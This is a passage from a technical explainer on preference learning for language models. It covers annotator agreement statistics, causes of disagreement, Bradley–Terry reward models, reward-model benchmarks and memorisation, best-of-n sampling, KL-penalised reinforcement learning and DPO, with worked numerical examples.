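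Researchers therefore often use a statistic such as Cohen's kappa (κ), which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means people agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, 73 per cent agreement gives a κ of 0.46 and 63 per cent gives 0.26. When the replies include strengths of preference, researchers can weight each disagreement by the square of its size. Two people who call opposite answers "much better" then lower κ far more than two who call opposite answers "slightly better". Krippendorff's alpha (α) is a similar measure that can handle more than two evaluators.

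*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports weighted κ for two datasets, calculated before anyone had removed the awkward cases. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair directly. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the answers separately, and the researchers treated the difference between the scores as a preference. The table compares their results with others.

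| Choices | Year | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, between contractors | 2022 | Same choice | 73% |
| Anthropic, researchers with crowdworkers | 2022 | Same choice | 63% |
| MultiPref, unfiltered | 2024 | Weighted κ | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 scores, unfiltered | 2024 | Weighted κ | 0.39 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, unfiltered | 2024 | Weighted κ | 0.49 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, filtered | 2024 | Weighted κ | 0.88 |
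| HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered | 2025 | Weighted κ | 0.89 |
| Crowdworkers in the study by de Langis and colleagues | 2025 | α | 0.25 |

The measures and the questions differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. The unfiltered figures show no sign that people agree more than they did in 2022, and the high figures come after filtering. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.84 when NVIDIA kept only the three closest choices on each pair and dropped the 10 per cent of pairs on which even those were too far apart. Dropping a further 22 per cent, where the average was no preference, raised it to 0.88. For the scores in the original dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that NVIDIA and its vendor excluded about half of all annotations. A κ of 0.89 therefore shows that the remaining choices are consistent, which is useful for training, but it is weak evidence of how often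 people agree.

Direct choices may produce more agreement than separate scores, as the two unfiltered HelpSteer2 figures suggest. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators' rankings also matched the group's more closely when they compared pairs (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave scores (0.71 to 0.87). One reason is that people use scales differently. One annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. This doesn't affect comparisons, because a harsh marker is harsh to both answers in a pair. However, de Langis and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found the two methods about equally reliable.

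### Carelessness, ambiguity and taste

Two evaluators may choose differently because one was careless, because the question has two reasonable meanings, or because they like different things. We can't tell which from one disagreement, but each cause should leave a different pattern across many. A careless evaluator's choices will look partly random, someone who dislikes long answers will repeatedly reject them, and an ambiguous question will tend to divide any group of evaluators. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn.

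Zhang and colleagues looked for the reasons evaluators disagreed in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. Evaluators favoured different answers in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted every likely cause, so one pair could have several.

The most common cause was length, which played a part in 38 per cent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer was 356 words long while the other was 53. Layout was a factor in 20 and 32 per cent respectively, and an unclear request in 20 and 22 per cent. In one unclear request, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One answer described itself as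 robust and scalable, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Factual errors and other faults in the answers played a part in only 14 and 24 per cent.

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from people's individual preferences rather than annotation mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the evaluators. An evaluator might choose the 356-word answer because they want a detailed guide to necklaces, or because they read three lines and were impressed by the length. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes (κ just under 0.6).

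*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers some evidence that ambiguity only partly explains why people disagree, though its participants sorted texts into categories rather than choosing between answers. The researchers gave 165 crowdworkers a mixture of easy and difficult texts from earlier studies. The crowdworkers disagreed more on the ambiguous texts, but they agreed less with other human coders on both easy and hard tasks, so some of them were probably less careful or less skilled.

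Evaluators may disagree because some are careless, because the prompt is unclear, or because their tastes differ, and each cause should be handled differently. Test questions can expose careless evaluators, and better instructions can settle how to read an unclear prompt. A difference in taste needs no correction, since it shows that some users want the short answer and others the long one. Filtering by agreement removes all three kinds of disagreement. *HelpSteer2* acknowledges that evaluators may differ because of personal preference without having misunderstood the task.

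### What evaluators read before choosing

Another way to separate these causes is to watch people make the choice. De Langis and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and recruited 300 people through the research platform Prolific, with three people judging each pair. All the text on the screen was blurred, and participants moved the mouse over the words to read them. The program recorded which words they uncovered and for how long, which roughly approximates eye tracking without needing a laboratory.

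The researchers used these records to work out how much of the text people read, how fast they read it, how often they moved between the prompt and the answers, and whether they returned to text they had already read. They also noted loops, in which a person went back and forth between the two answers. The answers appeared in random order, and participants showed no preference for either position.

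People reread something in 54 per cent of comparisons. They went back to the answer they chose in 38 per cent of cases and to the one they rejected in 25 per cent. Of those who reread anything, 74 per cent looked last at the answer they chose, which looks like a final check. People also skipped more of the rejected answer, and most of the skipped words were near the end. On average, they spent time on about 55 per cent of the words in the answers. Readers normally pass over words such as "a" and "the", which explains some of this, but many people had clearly made up their minds before they finished reading.

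Disagreement seems to go with hesitation more than with haste. People who disagreed uncovered about as much of the text as people who agreed (57 against 58 per cent) and read slightly more slowly (338 milliseconds a word against 315), which suggests that carelessness was not the main cause. They also moved between sections a little more and were more likely to loop between the answers, although rereading was more common among people who agreed. One would expect hesitation when two answers are close or when each is better in a different way.

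These differences are small, and they don't show that rereading makes people agree. Blurring the text also makes reading slower and more tiring, so it may have encouraged participants to stop early. Careless readers can agree with one another too, for instance if they all stop after a strong opening paragraph. A false claim in the last paragraph then won't count against an answer, even though the label applies to the whole answer. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking evaluators comprehension questions about the later parts of the answers.

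### Evaluators who use language models

An evaluator can also skip the reading by pasting both answers into a chatbot and asking which is better. There seems to be no published estimate of how often people do this when choosing between answers. The nearest evidence concerns tasks in which crowdworkers write text. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers that came from a language model. For the share of crowdworkers who use language models, the paper cites a 2023 estimate of 30 to 40 per cent, and a 2025 study in which 34 per cent of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

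These figures may not apply to preference choices. Clicking on an answer takes less effort than writing one, so workers have less reason to get help. But comparing two long answers about an unfamiliar subject is hard, and a chatbot can do it in seconds. Chatbot use is also harder to detect in choices, because they have no writing style to check. The researchers in the survey mostly detected it by writing style or by workers finishing too fast. Reviewers can examine NVIDIA's written explanations, but a chatbot can write those too. NVIDIA's vendors took steps to keep language models out of the work, though such safeguards tend to reduce their use without ending it.

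If evaluators do use a chatbot, the label records the chatbot's preference even though it is presented as human. The chatbot may have its own biases, such as GPT-4's tendency to favour its own answers. Agreement may also rise, because people who ask the same chatbot will often get the same reply. Filtering by agreement can then make the labels less accurate by discarding choices that people made themselves. Suppose three evaluators judge for themselves and give −2, −1 and 1, while two others ask the same chatbot and both enter 2. NVIDIA's method would keep the three closest choices, 1, 2 and 2, and conclude that the second answer is better, even though two of the three people who judged for themselves preferred the first.

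*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) identifies preference labelling as a task where workers' use of language models is especially worrying, and proposes a way to detect it. The method collects a language model's answers to the same questions and checks whether workers agree with one another more than those answers would explain. People who did their own work should share some judgements that the model lacks. In tests on two sets of subjective labels, human answers showed this extra agreement. However, the tests compared suspected answers with answers from the same model the workers were suspected of using, and a developer would not normally know which model that was.

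## Turning choices into a score

Most reward models turn evaluators' choices into scores using the Bradley–Terry model. As a formula, it is:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The logistic function, σ, turns any number z into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins about 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points higher wins about 95 per cent.

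Suppose answer H, written by a person, scores 0 and answer M, written by a machine, scores 0.4. Answer V has the same text as M, laid out as a list, and scores 0.8. M beats H about 60 per cent of the time, because σ(0.4) is 0.599. V also scores 0.4 more than M, so it beats M about 60 per cent of the time. V scores 0.8 more than H and beats it about 69 per cent of the time.

Lambert's *Reward Modeling* starts from an equivalent form of the rule that makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Each answer has a strength, e^r, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two answers' strengths. H has a strength of 1, M of 1.49 and V of 2.23, so V beats H about 69% of the time (2.23 / 3.23). This figure follows from the other two comparisons, so nobody has to compare V with H. That saves a lot of work, but it assumes that people's choices fit the rule, and they may not.

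We know that V and M differ only in layout because we set up the example that way. A developer who saw only the three scores couldn't tell whether V was tidier, more accurate or more flattering than M. Layout also accounts for only half of V's 0.8 lead over H. The other 0.4 comes from the text, which V shares with M.

### Fitting scores to the choices

A small layer added to the language model converts its internal representation of the end of the answer into the score. Developers adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, the probability of the recorded choice is σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to work with, and changing the sign gives something to minimise. The result for each pair is the training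 loss:

Loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores M 0.4 higher than H, which gives M a probability of about 0.6 of being chosen. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the evaluator's choice, so it is about 0.51 if the evaluator chose M and 0.91 if the evaluator chose H. Training changes the scores to reduce this loss. Each choice pushes on the gap between the scores with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the other answer, so unexpected choices push harder. A choice of M widens the gap with a push of 0.4, while a choice of H narrows it with a push of 0.6. If 60 out of 100 evaluators choose M, the pushes cancel out (60 × 0.4 = 40 × 0.6) and the gap stays at 0.4.

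The data usually contains only one label for each pair, but the reward model can still predict probabilities like 60 per cent because the same network scores every answer. When the labels on similar pairs conflict, the model learns an intermediate gap between the two answers' scores. If the labels all agree, widening the gap always lowers the loss, however large it already is.

Evaluators can also rank several answers at once. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had evaluators rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when they were scattered through the training data. The researchers therefore processed all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses, so a prompt with nine answers didn't count six times as much as a prompt with four.

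### Why only differences count

If we add 100 to the scores of H, M and V, every predicted win rate stays the same. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an answer is 80 per cent good. One reward model from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference project gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on a standard set of test answers.

Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt also leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss only compares answers to the same prompt. An answer about crows that scores 2 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer about pumpkins that scores 1. This matters when developers use the scores to pick the best answers from a large dataset, but not when they pick the best of several answers to one prompt.

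In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this use on 378 prompts with 1,512 answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They kept the 30 per cent of answers that each of six reward models scored highest. These answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt from each answer's score. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the top 30 per cent fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

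So the part of the score that Bradley–Terry training doesn't constrain held useful information, even in the three reward models trained on pairs. Presumably this is because the same network scores answers to every prompt, so what it learns about poor answers to one prompt carries over to other prompts. But developers can't rely on this. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models with and without each prompt's average rating. The models trained without it were slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, but they selected worse answers from the whole pool.

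### Ties, strong preferences and ratings

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties. Developers can forbid them, as NVIDIA did, drop tied pairs from the data, or extend the model. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes Davidson's 1970 extension, which adds a parameter for how readily comparisons end in a tie and gives a probability for each of the three results. Dropping ties is simpler, but it removes evidence that some differences don't matter to people. If evaluators had called V and M equal, for example, that would be a good reason not to reward lists.

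A label that records only the winner also loses the strength of the preference, and Lambert describes this as the most common practice. There are two ways to keep it. Suppose an evaluator calls M "much better" than H, which NVIDIA codes as a strength of 3. Meta's Llama 2 used a margin loss, which subtracts the strength from the gap between the scores before applying σ. If M's score is only 0.4 higher than H's, the margin raises the loss from 0.51 to 2.67, and the loss stays high until M leads by well over 3. NVIDIA's scaled loss instead multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength, giving 1.54, as if the pair had appeared in the data three times. Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3 because its improvements were diminishing.

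If evaluators have rated each answer separately, developers can train the model to predict those ratings. This is called regression, and the loss is the square of the difference between the predicted rating and the real one. The scores can be interpreted without comparing answers, since a 4 means a perfectly helpful answer whatever the prompt. Developers can also convert ratings into pairs by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner, though NVIDIA's early experiments with this gave poor results.

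The two approaches were hard to compare because nobody had published both kinds of label for the same answers. In 2024 Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA collected both for HelpSteer2-Preference and trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They tested the reward models on *RewardBench* (2024), which has one chosen and one rejected answer for each prompt and measures how often a reward model scores the chosen one higher.

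| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, winner only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

The best versions of the two approaches differ by 0.3 points on about 3,000 comparisons, which is too little to favour either. The researchers concluded that the choice of approach matters less than making full use of the information in the labels. However, the margin loss used the strength of preference and did not improve the overall score. Combining the two approaches worked best, and a further adjustment raised the combined model's score to 94.1, the highest on the benchmark at the time.

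### Where a single score fails

Bradley–Terry scores rank answers from worst to best, but people's choices don't always fit a single ranking. Suppose evaluators prefer M to H, V to M, and H to V, each 60 per cent of the time. This could happen if different features stand out in different comparisons. M might beat H on detail, V might beat M on layout, and H might beat V because a person's prose seems warmer next to a list. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50 per cent for each comparison, so the scores retain none of the evaluators' preferences. A model judge that reads both answers together can reproduce a cycle, but its choices then can't be reduced to one score per answer.

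The model also assumes that evaluators are interchangeable, as *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) points out. Suppose five of eight evaluators like lists and choose V over M nine times in ten, while the other three dislike lists and choose M nine times in ten. V wins (5 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1) / 8 = 60 per cent of the comparisons, so the reward model puts V 0.4 ahead, as if all eight people slightly preferred lists. The first group's choices alone would put V 2.2 ahead, and the second group's 2.2 behind. A system trained on the combined score will produce more lists for everyone, including the people who strongly dislike them.

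Averaging can even reverse a majority's choice. Suppose 55 out of 100 evaluators rank three answers V, M, H from best to worst, and the other 45 rank them M, H, V. V beats M by 55 to 45. But M beats H every time, while V beats H only 55 times, so M wins 72.5 per cent of its comparisons overall and V wins 55 per cent. If evaluators compare every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry scores follow this overall order. The best-fitting scores put M on top and predict that it will beat V 63 per cent of the time, although it actually does so only 45 per cent of the time.

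Ordering answers this way amounts to a Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the rule favours compromise answers, which no group strongly objects to, over answers that divide people. A developer may want compromise answers from a system that gives everyone the same answer, but they make less sense if the system could adapt to each person, for example by giving lists to people who like them.

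Splits of this kind may be common. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) looked at answers in HelpSteer2 that several people had rated for helpfulness. The ratings fell into separate clusters for 28 per cent of the answers, and 24 per cent had both low and high ratings. With only a few ratings per answer, some of these clusters must be due to chance or carelessness.

One fix is to estimate how reliable each evaluator is and give less weight to the unreliable ones. This helps with carelessness, but it can misclassify people with minority tastes as unreliable. Wang, He and colleagues propose a reward model that produces a range of scores for each answer. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and answer, until a score remains. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can cluster around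 two values if people are likely to disagree.

The scores formed separate groups for 63 per cent of the answers that some people rated low and others rated high, but also for 38 per cent of those whose ratings were within a point of each other. So the method detects disagreement, though not very precisely. It is more useful for showing when to distrust a prediction. In one test of helpfulness, setting aside the most uncertain 30 per cent of pairs raised accuracy from 81 to 88 per cent. But when the researchers used this reward model to train a system, they averaged its scores into one number, so the system still couldn't learn that different people wanted different answers.

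### How good reward models are

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs it has not seen, but a model that scores well may not be useful. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to give worse results when used for training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of reward models, built from 1,865 prompts. About 70 per cent are real questions from users that had not appeared in earlier tests. In most categories the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, so guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time. One category tests precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Another, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every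 right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the gaps among the right ones.

The table shows some of the leading results. The Skywork models are reward models that give each answer a single score, and the others are model judges.

| Model | Overall | Factual accuracy | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 81.2 |
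| LMUnit (72 billion parameters) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 79.9 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 83.7 |

A September 2026 comparison by Wang, He and colleagues covers five benchmarks. Skywork's Qwen3-8B model had the highest average, 76.9, with only 8 billion parameters. The researchers report that NVIDIA's model, which had scored 94.1 on the first RewardBench, scored 76.7 on the second. Their own model averaged 66.2, about four points better than an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, but more than half of that gain came from one benchmark.

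RewardBench 2 mostly measures whether a reward model can recognise a correct answer, because programs, model judges and the researchers' own checks decided which answers were right. Predicting what people choose is a different task. On a set of human preferences in the September comparison, Qwen3-8B matched people's choices 70.6 per cent of the time, while most of the other models matched them 57 to 65 per cent of the time. Evaluators in earlier projects agreed with one another only 63 to 73 per cent of the time, so there may not be much room for improvement.

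A reward model's benchmark score is a good predictor of how well it works in best-of-n sampling. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, the correlation between the models' benchmark scores and the quality of the answers they picked was 0.87. The score is a much weaker predictor of results in reinforcement learning, where some high-scoring reward models did badly because they had been built from a different language model than the one they were used to train.

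Studies from 2026 disagree about whether single-score reward models are still better than models that write out a judgement. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that most of the best models for judging long answers gave single scores, though judgement-writing models did better on reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that single-score models were ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from scaling to 70 billion, while judgement-writing models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. When *RRC* (2026) trained both kinds on the same preferences, the judgement-writing kind ranked answers better, but the single-score kind was more suitable for reinforcement learning.

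Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's selection test includes much newer models as judges. In October 2026 they reported that the answers Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 selected were rated 3.23 and 3.26 on average, no better than the six reward models' selections, though those models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

### What reward models memorise

A reward model may predict a choice correctly because it has learned a general pattern or because it has memorised that pair of answers. To tell these apart, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on 25 different subsets of a dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that the reward models trained on it gave to the user's actual choice, minus the average from those that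 weren't trained on it. A pair that averaged 0.9 when included and 0.4 when left out would score 0.5. They did this for two datasets, PRISM with about 58,000 pairs and COMMUNITY with 137,000.

Verhoeven and colleagues found that memorisation was concentrated on pairs where users had a strong preference, whereas ideally a reward model would learn general rules from the easy pairs and memorise only the difficult exceptions. They suggest that widening the gap between the two answers' scores on strong-preference pairs is a safe way to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss. In PRISM, the training loss depended on how strongly users preferred an answer, which could produce this pattern by itself. But that can't be the whole explanation, because COMMUNITY showed the same pattern without using preference strength in this way.

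The reward models also memorised accidental patterns in how researchers had collected the data. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to favour the style of some over others, so they had to memorise the cases where a user preferred an answer from a less popular model. This is the source confound again, with 21 sources instead of two. In COMMUNITY, the reward models were worse at predicting unseen choices by users with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment.

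On unseen pairs, the reward models relied too heavily on simple signs of a preferred answer, especially its length and whether it did what the user asked. They had to memorise pairs where the user preferred a short answer or a refusal. They also did markedly worse on unseen pairs where only the chosen answer accepted the user's view of a situation without question.

These results are associations, so they don't prove that any feature caused the memorisation. The features explained 33 to 39 per cent of the variation in memorisation. Five runs without each pair give only a rough estimate of how well the reward models do on unseen data. A smaller repeat of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

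If the findings are right, testing a reward model on unseen pairs from the same dataset can make it look better than it is. Those pairs come from the same language models and the same kinds of users as the training data, so a reward model that has learned to recognise a popular model's style will still do well. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend leaving all data from some language models or groups of users out of training, then testing the reward model on that data.

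## Training the system to produce preferred answers

A reward model only scores answers, so developers still need a way to give users high-scoring answers more often. They can generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, train the system by reinforcement learning, or train it directly on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each method also carries over any shortcut in the evaluators' choices or the scores, such as favoring answers because they are long.

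### Keeping the best of several answers

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the system and shows the user the highest-scoring one, without changing the system. In the earlier example, the answers H, M and V score 0, 0.4 and 0.8. If the system gives each of them a third of the time, the user sees V whenever at least one of the n draws is V, which has a probability of 1 − (2/3)^n. That is 56 per cent with two draws, 80 per cent with four and 98 per cent with ten.

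Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it would return V just as often whether V scored 0.41 or 40. A tiny lead therefore has the same effect as a huge one, even if the lead comes from an error in the reward model.

KL divergence is the usual measure of how far a method has moved the answers from the reference model's. It is the average, over the new system's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. It is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n the formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.6 for 4 answers, 3.2 for 64 and only 10 for 60,000. So best-of-n stays fairly close to the reference model, but the system has to generate n answers every time a user asks a question.

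### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the system so that, once trained, it needs to generate only one answer per prompt. The algorithm makes an answer more probable if it scores better than expected and less probable if it scores worse. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used for InstructGPT, gets the expected score from an extra trained component. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is newer, uses the average score of several answers to the same prompt. If those answers are H, M and V, the average is 0.4, so GRPO makes V (0.4 above average) more probable and H (0.4 below) less probable, and leaves M alone.

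With nothing to hold it back, this training would lead the system to give the top-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise:

average of r(y) − β × (KL divergence from the reference model)

Here r(y) is the score of answer y, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the system may settle on a few high-scoring answers.

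We can work out what the best system under this objective would look like. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained system gives answer y, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability. Suppose we move a sliver of probability from one answer to another. If the system is already at its best, the move can't improve the objective, so an extra sliver must be worth the same on every answer. Its worth on answer y is r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), less a constant that is the same for all answers. Setting this equal across answers and solving for π(y) gives:

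π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ideal training multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(r(y)/β) and then divides by Z. An answer that the reference model almost never gives will stay rare unless its score is very high.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

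The table applies this formula to H, M and V, starting from equal odds.

| | H | M | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| β = 1 | 21% | 32% | 47% |
| β = 0.5 | 12% | 27% | 61% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 98% |

When β is 1, the system gives V 2.23 times as often as H, matching the odds that evaluators prefer V to H. A smaller β raises those odds to the power 1/β, so they become about 5 to 1 when β is 0.5 and nearly 3,000 to 1 when β is 0.1.

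V differs from M only in being laid out as a list, and only 60 out of 100 evaluators would choose V. Yet with β at 0.1, the trained system produces the list 98 per cent of the time. If the reference model used the list in 1 per cent of its answers and the plain version in the rest, the same training would raise the list's share to 36 per cent.

This isn't a fault in the algorithm, since the answer that 60 per cent of people prefer is a reasonable choice if a developer has to give everyone the same one. But the formula magnifies a difference in scores whatever caused it, so the system would produce V just as often if the reward model had put it 0.4 ahead by mistake.

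Values of β this low are ordinary. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment, though the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores. In practice, training usually stops before the system reaches the ideal solution shown in the table.

### What WebGPT found

In 2021 Nakano and colleagues used both methods to improve the largest WebGPT model trained only to imitate demonstrations. Evaluators preferred the best of 64 answers to that model's ordinary answers 68 per cent of the time, and preferred the answers of the model trained by reinforcement learning 58 per cent of the time. Choosing the best of several answers from the reinforcement-learning model was hardly better than choosing from the imitation model's answers.

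Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning. It used much more computing for each answer. The web is unpredictable, and a system with 64 attempts can visit many more sites and then pick the best result with hindsight. The reward model had mostly learned from answers by imitation and best-of-n systems, so it may have been easier to exploit with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning. The advantage of visiting more sites wouldn't apply to a system that answers from memory.

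A badly tuned baseline can also make a new method's gain look much larger. Nakano and colleagues found that carefully tuning their imitation model was enough to close much of the gap they had first seen between it and the reinforcement-learning model.

This result is now mostly of historical interest, since it comes from one project that used GPT-3 and an early form of this training. But it shows that two methods can get quite different results from the same reward model.

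### Training directly on the choices

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the solution above and turns it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

This means that we can treat any trained system as a reward model. The answers it gives more often than the reference model does are the ones it scores highly. Nobody can calculate Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible text. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and since β log Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, it cancels out. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

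Loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

The loss is easy to compute. For each preference pair, developers calculate the probability of each answer under the system and under the reference model, then adjust the system to lower the loss. The system doesn't have to write anything during training.

Before training, the system and the reference model are the same, so every ratio is 1, each answer in a pair has a predicted 50 per cent chance of winning, and the loss is 0.69. If an evaluator chose V over M, an update makes V more probable relative to M. As with a reward model, pairs that the system already orders correctly get little weight in the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could make a model's output degenerate.

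DPO also turns evaluators' slight preferences into strong ones in the system. If 60 out of 100 evaluators choose V over M, the opposing labels balance when the two terms in the loss differ by about 0.4. With β at 0.1, V has then become about 55 times as probable as M, the same ratio as before. If the labels on similar pairs all agree, the gap can keep widening, as it can with a reward model, so the system can drift much further than the choice of β would suggest.

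In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did slightly better than PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58 per cent of the time. In a test on dialogue, the researchers couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat even an untrained model, so that test is weak evidence of how well reinforcement learning can work.

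DPO's loss depends only on how probable the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to other texts that no evaluator has compared. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes this problem in a system for adjusting sound, which has to answer in a strict format. When β was low, DPO on a fixed set of pairs broke down on a test of whether answers kept to that format. GRPO kept to the format every time, even with no KL penalty. However, GRPO's reward included an immediate penalty for breaking the format, so it had direct feedback on what the test measured.

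### Old answers and fresh ones

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for offline training, in which developers collect all the pairs before training starts. Training changes the system's answers, so they can come to differ from the ones in the pairs. Suppose the pairs compare plain paragraphs with short lists, and evaluators mostly prefer the lists. Halfway through training, the system may be writing lists inside lists, and the pairs don't show whether people like those.

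Online training keeps collecting new answers from the system as it changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the steps for online DPO. The current system writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, the system is trained on that pair with the DPO loss, and the cycle repeats. Online DPO therefore uses the reward model that DPO was meant to avoid, though it still doesn't need PPO's extra component for predicting scores.

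*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. It used one reward model throughout and 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. The DPO runs differed mainly in how often the training switched to answers from the latest version of the system. The table shows results on two tests of general helpfulness, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a model judge compares answers.

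| Training | Source of the answers | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Starting model only | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | Updated every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | Updated every step | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Updated every step | 75.2 | 54.3 |

*The AlpacaEval win rates adjust for length. The judge was GPT-4 for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard.*

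Offline DPO improved the model, but clearly less than every method that used fresh answers. Neither online DPO nor GRPO was better on both tests, so the freshness of the answers seems to matter more than the algorithm. The same pattern appeared in mathematics, where a program checked the results. On 500 problems, the starting model got 47 per cent right and the model trained with offline DPO got 54 per cent, while the models trained on fresher answers all got between 57 and 59 per cent.

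No people judged any of these answers, so the 83 per cent win rate from a model judge may not match users' preferences. But the mathematics results show the same pattern, and a bias shared by models, such as favouring lists, can't explain those.

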